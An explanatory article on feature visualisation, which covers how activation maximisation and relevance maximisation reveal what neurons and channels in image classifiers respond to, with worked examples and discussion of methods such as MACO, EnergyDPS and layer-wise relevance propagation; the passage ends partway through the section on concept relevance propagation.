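# Finding what single neurons and channels respond to by maximising activation or relevance

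## Neurons, channels and attribution maps

Activation maximisation and relevance maximisation are two ways of finding out what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure gradually adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network gives the right answers on a large set of examples. The finished network contains no record of what each part computes. To investigate a part, a researcher looks for the inputs that activate it most (activation maximisation, or ActMax) or the inputs on which it contributes most to the network's answer (relevance maximisation, or RelMax). If the pictures found this way all contain fur, the part probably has something to do with fur. Such pictures are generally called feature visualisations.

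A good deal of research has examined how far to trust that "probably". Most of it concerns networks that classify images, so we begin with an image classifier.

### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier receives a photograph and returns a probability for each entry on a fixed list of classes, such as a thousand kinds of animal and object. The photograph goes in as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. These numbers then pass through a series of layers, each of which takes in a block of numbers and outputs another. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical example called CaffeNet, a copy of the network AlexNet. It has five convolutional layers, some pooling layers that shrink the grid, and three fully connected layers at the end. AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters,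 which is too many to understand the network by reading its weights one by one.

Filters do the work in a convolutional layer. A filter is a small block of weights that fits over a small patch of the input. The computer multiplies each value in the patch by the weight lying over it, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

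Here the x's are the values in the patch, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Suppose a filter covers three grey pixels in a row, with weights −1, 0 and +1 and b = 0. On a patch that runs from dark to bright (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), the result is 0.8. On a uniformly grey patch, it is 0. On a patch that runs from bright to dark, the sum is −0.8, which becomes 0. So this filter detects edges with the bright side on the right.

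A filter moves across the whole image and produces one number at each position. The filter applied at one position is a neuron, and its output for a given image is its activation. All the neurons that share a filter make up a channel. A layer with 64 filters, each applied at 56 × 56 positions, has 64 channels and 200,704 neurons. A filter in the next layer covers a small patch of all 64 channels at once, so it can respond to combinations, such as a dark disc inside a pale ring.

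The neurons of a channel share their weights, so they measure the same feature in different places, and researchers usually study the channel as a whole. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced RelMax, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) assume for simplicity that each channel stands for exactly one concept, a pattern that a person can recognise and name. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a concept may spread over several channels and that some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

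Fully connected layers have no such grid. Each neuron has its own weights on all the outputs of the previous layer, so the single neuron is the natural thing to study. The word "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel. The last layer has one neuron for each class, and a final step called softmax turns their outputs into probabilities that add up to one.

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the input that can influence it. With filters of 3 × 3 pixels, a neuron in the first layer depends on nine pixels. A common next step is pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square. After pooling, a neuron in a second 3 × 3 layer depends on a region of 8 × 8 pixels. Both the receptive field and the features grow with depth. Qin and colleagues describe the first layer as picking up edges and coloured blobs, and deeper layers as responding to general shapes and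 then to parts of objects. The receptive field is only an upper bound on the size of the pattern that excites a neuron, and deep in the network that pattern may fill just a small part of it.

### What an attribution map shows

People who want to know why an image classifier gave a particular answer usually encounter attribution maps first. An attribution map is a heatmap laid over the image that measures how much each pixel or small region contributed to the answer. Some methods for making these maps cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. Others use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes, or pass the output's score back through the network layer by layer.

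A heatmap is normally computed for one image and one output. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads handwritten digits. When they start from the output for a single digit, red pixels are evidence for that digit and blue pixels are evidence against it. Starting from all the outputs at once superimposes the maps for the different digits, so the colours no longer have a clear meaning.

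Even a heatmap for a single class may not show which features of the marked region mattered. The same paper has a classifier that names bird species, and for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap marks the bird's head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the stripe mattered for its colour or its shape, whether the eye mattered for its colour or its outline, or how much the head contributed compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other species add little, because Achtibat and colleagues find that they almost always mark the head or upper body.

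They give a similar example with faces. A network that estimates age produces heatmaps centred on the eyes for a small child, an adult in the late twenties and a person over sixty. Looking inside the network, the authors connect the three estimates to quite different features: large irides and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the younger adult, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest. The heatmaps are clearly similar, but the descriptions of these features are the authors' interpretations of example pictures and are open to dispute.

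The difficulty doesn't depend on the choice of birds and faces as examples, even if they were chosen to suit the new method. A standard heatmap gives each pixel one number, and a stripe's redness occupies exactly the same pixels as its shape, so making that number more accurate couldn't separate the two. Different channels inside the network may have handled colour and shape, but the backward pass adds their contributions together by the time it reaches the pixels.

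Adding the channels' relevance together in one heatmap can also distort their relative importance, because brightness shows relevance per pixel rather than a channel's total relevance. For a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues split the heatmap into the shares of channels they had identified with "fur", "eye" and "snout". Fur contributed more to the answer than the eye did, but the eye stands out in the ordinary heatmap because the eye and snout channels both concentrate their relevance on those few pixels, while the relevance of fur is spread thinly over the whole coat.

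Achtibat and colleagues distinguish "where" from "what": an attribution map shows where the important part of the image is, but not what the network detected there. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) also argue in *VITAL* that attribution scores give only a partial understanding of a decision, and Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) motivate *ConEx* by observing that many visual explanation methods highlight pixels but struggle to connect them to meaningful concepts. Heatmaps can still be useful, because location is sometimes most of the answer. If the heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlights a watermark, something has clearly gone wrong. But a heatmap that highlights a bird's head doesn't show which of the head's many properties mattered. Finding that out requires studying what the units inside the network respond to.

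### The preferred stimulus

Neuroscientists studied what single cells respond to long before deep networks existed. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the approach to experiments by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording the firing of cells in its primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. An image that makes a cell fire strongly is called its preferred stimulus. Later researchers used the same technique to find cells further along the visual pathway that responded to faces, and others that responded to the actress Halle Berry.

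The visual pathway resembles image classifiers fairly closely. Cells early in the pathway have small receptive fields and respond to edges and lines. Cells in later areas have larger receptive fields and respond to shapes and objects, and cells in area IT respond to entire faces.

An experimenter who records a cell's responses to images learns only about the images shown. A cell that fires for a bar of light might fire more strongly for something nobody thought to show it. Experimenters can get around this limitation in an artificial network, because every weight is known and a computer can calculate how a unit's activation would change if any pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

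*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to see what units in a network's deeper layers respond to. Researchers could already display the first layer as pictures, because its weights line up with the pixels, but they couldn't do this for deeper layers. Erhan and colleagues first considered the method neuroscientists used, which was to run through the training or test images and keep those that activated a unit most. But it was unclear how many images to keep, what those images had in common, and which part of each image caused the response. So they searched for the best possible input instead, starting from random pixels and changing them step by step in whichever direction raised the activation (gradient ascent). They called this activation maximisation.

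Their networks were small and had learned to model images without labels. Some were trained on 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and others on 100,000 patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels. They ran the search from nine random starts and were surprised by the results. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. Some patterns for third-layer units in the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits, and some for units trained on natural images looked like corners. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network to check that it didn't simply excite every unit, and found that it excited mostly that unit and not its neighbours.

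However, the authors reported that on patches of 20 × 20 pixels the search no longer settled on a single answer. They suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple data, though they hoped that convolutional networks would make larger images manageable. According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), other researchers then used the method on a deep auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Researchers later applied the method to image classifiers.

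The idea has since returned to neuroscience, where it began. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes computer-optimised images designed to excite chosen regions of the human visual system, with an artificial network standing in for the brain during the search.

### Two choices

Picturing what a unit does requires two decisions. The first, which Erhan and colleagues had already faced, is whether to select a real input or synthesise a new one.

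A real photograph is recognisable, and the network could encounter it in use. However, it was not designed to isolate what a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the cause could be either the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack the most informative images, and the top nine images, a common number to inspect, may show only one of several kinds of thing that excite the unit. Synthesising images avoids the dependence on a dataset and gives the experimenter more control. But an unrestricted search often produces unrecognisable high-frequency noise that excites the unit very strongly, so experimenters have to steer the search towards natural-looking images. It is then hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from this constraint.

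The second decision is how to define "best". Activation measures how strongly the unit responds, which depends on the input and the layers before the unit. Relevance is the share of a chosen output that an attribution method assigns to the unit, so it also depends on the layers after the unit. The two measures can rank the same input differently. For example, a channel that responds to grass may activate strongly on a photograph of a bird on a lawn. If the later layers don't use the grass to identify the bird's species, the photograph ranks high by activation but low by relevance for that species. Achtibat and colleagues describe the question behind their ranking as "How, and for which samples, does the model use the neuron in practice?"

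Choosing pictures by relevance is better than choosing them by activation if the aim is to explain the network's answers, but it has two drawbacks. The researcher must choose an output, so a channel can have one set of pictures for "puma" and another for "spider's web", whereas ActMax gives a single set. The researcher must also calculate relevance with an attribution method, whereas activations can be read directly from the network, and any fault in the method's rules affects which pictures are chosen.

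The choice between maximising activation and maximising relevance is in principle independent of the choice between selecting images and synthesising them. ActMax exists in both selected and synthesised versions. RelMax as published only selects. Achtibat and colleagues sort the images in an existing dataset by relevance and keep the top few. They avoid synthesis because, they say, natural-looking synthetic images remain hard to produce and people tend to find synthetic images harder to interpret than real ones.

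The method of Görgün and colleagues comes closest to synthesis by relevance, because it uses relevance while generating an image. It normally measures the relevance of earlier features to the unit under study, whereas RelMax measures the relevance of the unit to the network's output. It then adjusts the image until the network's internal activations, weighted by relevance, have roughly the same distribution as they do for a set of real images, instead of maximising a relevance score as RelMax does.

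## How inputs are found by maximising activation

Activation maximisation turns the question of what excites a unit into an optimisation problem. If a(x) is the unit's activation on an input x, the aim is to find

x* = argmax a(x)

which means the input on which a(x) is largest. Training a network adjusts the weights while the examples stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the example changes.

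### The search

Nobody can solve this equation directly for a deep network, because the activation depends on the pixels through millions of weights and many non-linear steps. Researchers climb towards a high activation instead:

1. Freeze the trained weights and pick a unit.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the image forward through the network and read the unit's activation.
4. Work backwards to the gradient of that activation with respect to the input. This gives one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased.
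5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x, where ε is the step size.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the activation has nearly stopped rising or after a fixed number of rounds.

The climb usually ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A better image may exist elsewhere.

The experimenter also has to choose what to maximise. A neuron has one activation, but a channel has a grid of them, so the usual target for a channel is their sum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* with a channel target. DeepDream, the Google program whose hallucinatory pictures became popular in 2015, uses the same loop to increase the activations across a whole layer, typically starting from a photograph.

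For a neuron in the last layer, the target can be either the class's score before softmax or its probability afterwards. The probability can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall, and Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures from the raw scores. But Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the raw "hartebeest" score is likely to activate the "impala" neuron strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. To see what is special about one unit, they recommend maximising the logarithm of its softmax value, which rises when the unit's activation increases relative to the others in its layer.

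### A unit with three weights

A very small case shows what the search does and why it needs a limit. Take a unit that looks at three pixels in a row with weights (1, −2, 1). Measure each pixel as its difference from mid-grey, so that negative values are dark, and leave out the step that replaces negative totals with zero. The activation is

a(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃

This unit detects a thin dark line between two bright pixels. Its gradient is (1, −2, 1) for every input, so each step of size ε raises the activation by ε(1 + 4 + 1) = 6ε. The activation therefore grows without limit, and no input maximises it.

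Now suppose the input can have a length of at most 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The activation is the input's length times the weight vector's length times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when the input has length 1 and points the same way as the weights. The weight vector has length √6, so the best input is (1, −2, 1)/√6, or about (0.41, −0.82, 0.41), which gives an activation of √6 ≈ 2.45.

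The loop finds this answer quickly. It starts from (1, 0, 0), where the activation is 1, takes steps of size 0.5, and shrinks the input back to length 1 after each step. The activation rises to 2.14, then 2.39, then 2.44.

Erhan and colleagues used the same technique on their deep networks, rescaling the image after every step to the average length of the images in the dataset. They also pointed out that the input of limited length that most activates a first-layer unit is always proportional to the unit's filter. ActMax therefore gives the same pictures for that layer as displaying the filters directly.

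Even for the simple three-weight unit, the best input also depends on the kind of limit the experimenter chooses. If each pixel may range from −1 to 1 independently, its best input becomes (1, −1, 1), with an activation of 4. The middle pixel is now no stronger than its neighbours, although its weight is twice as large in magnitude.

### Why the result looks like noise

For a deep network, limiting the input's length is not enough to produce a recognisable image. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" neuron of CaffeNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a fine-grained pattern that doesn't look like anything.

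Gradient ascent produces images that look like static partly because images have so many pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each with its own entry in the gradient. Suppose these entries are all about 0.01 in size, with positive and negative signs mixed together. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation adds about 15 to the activation in total, if the gradient stays roughly constant. Brightening all the values by the same amount adds almost nothing, because the positive and negative entries cancel. Gradient ascent therefore makes many tiny, uncoordinated changes across the image.

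Olah and colleagues trace part of the high-frequency pattern to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, because both leave a checkerboard in the gradient. For instance, when pooling keeps only the largest of four values, the other three don't affect the output and so receive no gradient. The researchers add that nobody fully understands why the high-frequency patterns form.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) connects the noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The same loop produces adversarial examples when it starts from a photograph. In one well-known case, a network labelled a picture of a school bus "ostrich" after an almost invisible change to the image.

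The noisy images do excite the unit, often more than any photograph does, so the search has succeeded in maximising activation. But finding out what the unit responds to in use requires restricting the search to images that the network might plausibly receive. Every remedy below restricts the search in some way, and each affects the resulting image differently.

### Penalties and random shifts

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) that is large for implausible images:

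x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. A common choice for R is the squared length of the image, which pulls every pixel towards its value in the average image. This stops the runaway growth in the example of the three-weight unit, whose best input becomes the weight vector divided by 2λ. The penalty favours low-contrast images but does little about noise, because a smooth image and a speckled one of the same length get the same penalty.

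Total variation targets noise more directly. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle much more than a smooth gradient of colour. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* notes that these methods suppress edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves strong edges, reduces the problem somewhat.

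For the three-weight unit, the penalty can remove the feature that the unit detects. The unit's activation is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₂), which can never exceed the total variation |x₁ − x₂| + |x₃ − x₂|. If λ is below 1 and the length limit still applies, the best input is the same dark line as before. If λ is above 1, every input with any variation scores below zero, so the best input is uniform grey, on which the unit's activation is 0. A reader can't tell from the grey picture that the penalty has removed the line.

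Another remedy shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step. The search then maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions:

x* = argmax E[a(τ(x))]

where τ is a random transformation and E is the average over such transformations. A checkerboard that lines up with the network's pooling squares loses its effect when it moves by one pixel. A large curve or a patch of fur hardly changes. Olah and colleagues give their full recipe: 2,560 steps, with padding of 16 pixels, a shift of up to 16 pixels, a rescaling of up to 5 per cent, a rotation of up to 5 degrees, and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

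Random transformations work for the many features that survive them, but a unit that responds to lines at one exact angle, or to a texture with a spacing of two pixels, will produce a picture vaguer than what it actually responds to. Larger networks also need more transformations. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) write in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that Olah and colleagues needed about a dozen for networks like VGG, a convolutional classifier from 2014, and that no number of them is enough for recent architectures.

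Researchers combine these remedies. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several and reported that combining them gave clearer pictures. *SALVE* (2025) still uses a penalty on length, a total variation penalty and random transformations together. It applies them to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at a time.

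None of this ensures that the picture makes sense as a whole. The image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper rather than one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations: the network may have learned only local clues such as shiny green skin, or it may be easier for the search to add another piece of skin than to assemble a whole pepper. Starting from an average of real photographs, or concentrating the changes near the centre, makes the pictures more coherent but adds settings to tune.

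Optimising from several random starts seldom reveals the different kinds of thing a unit may respond to. Multifaceted feature visualisation instead starts from averages of different groups of photographs. Another method optimises several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Olah and colleagues warn that this reward can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

Most of these methods were designed for everyday photographs. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) applied activation maximisation to medical image classifiers and concluded that the simple version was not sufficient there. A classifier's accuracy could rise while the images generated from it became harder to interpret.

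### Searching in Fourier space

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. The search can change these amounts instead of the pixels, then convert the result back into pixels before each forward run.

That conversion alone would make little difference, so the method also rescales the waves. Natural images contain far more of the broad waves than of the fine ones, so the rescaling gives broad waves a larger weight. Suppose the amount of a wave in the image is w times the number the search adjusts. The gradient for that number is then multiplied by w, and the resulting change in the image is multiplied by w again, so plain gradient ascent moves the wave w² times as fast. A broad wave with weight 10 grows 100 times as fast as a fine wave with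 weight 1 and the same gradient. Large shapes therefore form before the static. Olah and colleagues treat colour in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of natural images rise and fall together.

Unlike a penalty, this method changes only the path the search takes, not the set of possible images or which of them is best. In practice, no search reaches the best image. Olah and colleagues found that the activation kept improving with exponentially more steps, and they couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it to a different local maximum. The bias depends on when the experimenter stops. Stopping early gives broad, smooth forms, while a much longer run may let the fine patterns return.

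Zhu and Cangelosi used Fourier space with random transformations to visualise three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, compares all the patches with one another, and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. It has no channels in the strict sense, so they picked one position in the list and combined the values at that position over all the patches. They ran 1,000 steps on every network. MobileNet, the smallest, produced clusters of ladybirds or butterflies, and the larger InceptionV3 produced more coherent scenes. The transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse.

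They take the clusters as a sign that MobileNet relies on local features. That could be right, but Nguyen and colleagues had warned that different architectures often need different settings for the best pictures. When every network gets the same number of steps, we can't tell whether the pictures differ because of what the networks learned or because the procedure suited some networks better than others.

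Fel and colleagues found a more basic problem with using the recipe on deep networks. They used it to make pictures for all thousand classes of a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each wave across them. The fine waves were much stronger than in the photographs of ImageNet, the standard set of labelled images for training classifiers. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that the extra weight on the broad waves only delays the fine patterns, which eventually appear if the network is deep enough.

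Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), removes the search's control over the strength of the waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Write r for the magnitudes and φ for the phases. MACO sets r to the average over natural images and searches only over φ:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here F⁻¹ converts the waves back into pixels. The search can still produce shapes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. An edge, for example, appears where the crests of many waves line up. The sum of the squared magnitudes equals the squared length of the image, up to a constant factor. Fixing the magnitudes therefore limits the length, as in the three-weight example, and also fixes how that length is divided between broad and fine detail. The penalty and its constant λ are no longer needed, and the only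 random transformations left are cropping and added noise.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 500 ImageNet classes by counting how often six other classifiers assigned its pictures to the intended class. For pictures made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the classifiers were right 64 to 96 per cent of the time with MACO and 25 to 61 per cent with the older Fourier method. The MACO pictures were also closer to real photographs of the class, as measured inside the networks.

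These scores show that the pictures contain features typical of the class. They are weaker evidence that the pictures explain the network being studied, because a feature peculiar to that network would score poorly on a test that uses six others. Fel and colleagues accept that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well, and that showing its spurious features may require images whose spectrum differs from that of natural images.

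Their measurements also show that the class score fell as the pictures became more like natural images. With the magnitudes fixed but no cropping or noise, the pictures reached a score of 11.7. Adding noise lowered it to about 8, and adding cropping lowered it to about 5.

MACO is biased by definition because it gives every picture the spectrum of an average photograph. It therefore can't produce the right spectrum for a unit that responds most to very fine mesh or large areas of flat colour. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a milder form of the problem when the search starts from a real photograph and keeps that photograph's own magnitudes. The results were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those of the ordinary Fourier recipe, and the paper suggests that MACO may be too restrictive for this use.

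### Generator networks

A different approach, introduced in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen et al., 2016), uses a second neural network to draw the image. This generator, G, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. It learned to reconstruct photographs from the codes they produced in a late layer of CaffeNet, and further training made its output more realistic.

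To picture a unit, the search changes the code h and leaves the weights of both networks alone:

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

In each round, the generator draws an image from the code, the network under study processes it, and the gradient passes back through both networks to the code. A small change in the code alters many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from photographs. The penalty R keeps the code within a normal range. The resulting images have natural colours and whole objects, which no method that adjusted single pixels had achieved.

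But this gain makes it harder to tell from a picture what a unit responds to. If the picture shows a candle on a table, the table may be there because the unit responds to it or because the generator learned that candles stand on tables. In the 2016 paper, the generator also didn't transfer equally well to other network architectures.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how strongly the generator's own biases shape the images it produces. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the generator, which had been trained on normal photographs, produced pictures in the swapped colours. It could also produce blurry and cut-up images. In another test, they searched for an image that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches without birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still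 mentioned one. The generator could have added a plausible bird, but its images instead revealed this fault in the captioning network. These cases show that a generator can produce kinds of images that were absent from its training data, but not how often it adds details that don't affect the unit's activation.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies gradient ascent to features of latent diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step from a compressed code. The method optimises the code rather than the pixels, starting from an image that the model generated with the chosen feature amplified. This gives the search a recognisable starting picture, though traces of that picture may remain in the result.

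### A distribution instead of a single image

Nguyen and colleagues had already described each remedy as an assumption about how likely each image is, written p(x). Using no penalty means assuming that every image is equally likely, and penalising squared length means assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to criticise searching for a single best image.

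With a penalty, the search looks for the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) is therefore an assumption about which images are likely. If R is total variation, the assumption is that images are smooth. Zhou and colleagues argue that the resulting picture mixes what the unit responds to with this hand-made assumption. They also argue that even with a perfect assumption, the peak of a distribution over many variables can be quite unlike its typical members. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every sequence that occurs has about 60 heads. The image at the peak may be just as atypical of the images that excite a unit.

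They propose looking for a whole distribution q of images. It must reach a chosen average activation m while staying as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q and is zero when the two distributions agree. Exactly one distribution satisfies these demands:

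q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

The constant β is set so that the average activation comes out at m, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every image keeps some probability, but those that excite the unit gain. For an invented fur detector and just three kinds of image, β = 2 gives:

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share in q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fur | 90% | 0 | 42.6% |
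| Some fur | 9% | 1 | 31.5% |
| Close-up of fur | 1% | 2 | 25.9% |

The average activation rises from 0.11 to 0.83. A larger β would shift more weight to the close-ups, and in the limit they would have all of it.

Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, draws images from q by using a diffusion model to approximate p. The model starts from noise and removes it in many steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, calculates the gradient of the activation on that estimate, and moves the image slightly along the gradient. This produces a set of varied images rather than one optimum.

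Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. They compared it with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that strongly activate the feature, so it can only show what a prompt can express. The researchers tuned all three methods to similar activations. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On another measure, NRQM, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer were nearly equal at 6.8 and 6.7, while MACO scored 4.5.

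Four people and two AI models also rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the set. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, and it also ranked first in the AI ratings. The difference in the people's ratings is large, but there were only four of them. The ratings cover only the three methods that generate pictures, so they don't show whether EnergyDPS does better than looking at photographs from a dataset.

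The theory addresses the problem of single optima more convincingly than the problem of assumptions. Zhou and colleagues replace crude assumptions, such as smoothness, with a much better model of photographs, but that model is still an assumption. They acknowledge that it may bias the pictures towards natural-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that are important for the network. As with earlier generators, a realistic detail may therefore come from the diffusion model rather than the network being studied. EnergyDPS is also slower than the optimisation methods and needs more memory.

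### Ranking a dataset

Selecting the most activating images from an existing dataset, instead of making new ones, requires no gradient, penalty or generator. The main decision is how to reduce a channel's grid of activations to a single number per image, so that the images can be ranked.

To rank images by how strongly they activate a channel, we can either add up the channel's activations over all positions or take the largest. These methods can produce quite different rankings. Suppose a channel has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions. Its activation is 0.2 everywhere on a photograph of a lawn, and on a photograph of a small bird it is 10 at 20 positions and 0 elsewhere. The lawn ranks higher by sum (about 627 versus 200), but the bird ranks higher by maximum (10 versus 0.2).

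| Photograph | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 627.2 | 0.2 |
| Small bird | 200 | 10 |

Ranking by the sum puts the lawn first, while ranking by the maximum puts the bird first. In general, the sum favours patterns that cover a large area or occur many times, even if the response is weak at each position. That suits textures such as grass and fur, but close-ups can fill the top places just because the pattern takes up more of the frame. The maximum favours a single strong response, however small the object, so it suits eyes, wheels and other compact parts. It also identifies the position responsible, so the researcher can crop the photograph to the receptive field there. However, one anomalous response is enough to put an image at the top.

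Synthesised images also depend on whether the target is a whole channel or a single neuron. Repeating a pattern across the image raises the sum over a channel, so tiling in the result may reflect the summing more than what the unit responds to. When the target is one neuron, only its receptive field receives any gradient, and the rest of the image stays as it started.

*DifFRACT* (2026) ranks text prompts by how strongly they activate features inside the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The researchers ran 100,000 prompts through the generator and recorded each feature's maximum activation over positions at each of four denoising steps. Each transcoder had 49,152 features, so saving the full grid of activations for every feature and prompt would have taken a huge amount of storage. Instead, the researchers chose 256 features per transcoder for display, took the five prompts that activated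 each most strongly, and reran only those prompts to record the full grids.

The amount of computation ranking needs depends mainly on the size of the dataset, since one forward run on an image gives the activations of every unit. A million images take a million forward runs. Synthesis has to start afresh for each unit. At 2,560 steps per picture, 10,000 channels would take 25.6 million forward runs and as many backward ones. For a single channel, synthesis needs only 2,560 of each, while ranking still needs a forward run for every image in the dataset.

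Zhou and colleagues criticise ranking too. If a researcher sets a threshold and draws from all the images above it, most may be barely above it, and moving the threshold slightly can change the selection. Keeping only the images with the highest activations avoids this, but they may show only part of what the unit responds to. As Olah and colleagues point out, a dataset contains images that activate a unit to every degree, so a researcher can partly remedy this by also inspecting those that activate it moderately or barely at all.

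## How inputs are found by maximising relevance

RelMax ranks images by how much a unit contributed to a chosen output. Achtibat and colleagues calculate this contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that divides the output's score among the units of each earlier layer in turn.

### Dividing up a score

Take a neuron j that receives inputs from several neurons i in the layer before. Each input contributes its activation times a weight, zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the neuron adds these contributions up to get zⱼ. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, LRP divides that relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

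Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

An earlier neuron usually feeds many later ones, so it collects a share from each of them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The calculation begins at the last layer. The researcher picks one output, sets its relevance to its score, and sets the relevance of all other outputs to zero.

For any neuron j, the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to 1, because zⱼ is the sum of the zᵢⱼ. The total relevance therefore stays the same from one layer to the next:

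Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

This property is called conservation, and it holds exactly only if the neurons have no added constant b. A constant also contributes to zⱼ, but its share of the relevance goes to none of the inputs. Replacing negative totals with zero needs no special treatment, because a neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to later neurons and so gets no relevance, while an active neuron passes its relevance on as before.

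A network with two pixels, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the whole calculation:

h₁ = max(0, p₁ + p₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2p₁ − p₂)

y = 2h₁ + h₂

With p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 1, both hidden units have an activation of 3 and the output is 9. h₁ contributes 6 of this and h₂ contributes 3, so these are their relevances. The relevance of h₁ is split between the pixels in the ratio 2 to 1, so pixel 1 gets 4 and pixel 2 gets 2. The pixels contributed 4 and −1 to h₂, which add up to its relevance of 3, so from h₂ pixel 1 gets 4 and pixel 2 gets −1.

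| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through h₂ | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Both together | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Pixel 2 supports the output through h₁ and opposes it through h₂, so it looks almost irrelevant in an ordinary heatmap, which shows only the bottom row. The same backward pass also computes the hidden units' relevances, 6 and 3. Achtibat and colleagues point out that researchers mostly ignored these numbers as a by-product, because a unit's relevance means little to someone who doesn't know what the unit detects.

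### Following one channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) keeps the rows of this table apart. It uses the same rule as LRP, but before relevance leaves a layer, CRP sets it to zero for every unit except the ones the researcher has chosen:

Rᵢ←ⱼ(x|θ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ(x|θ)

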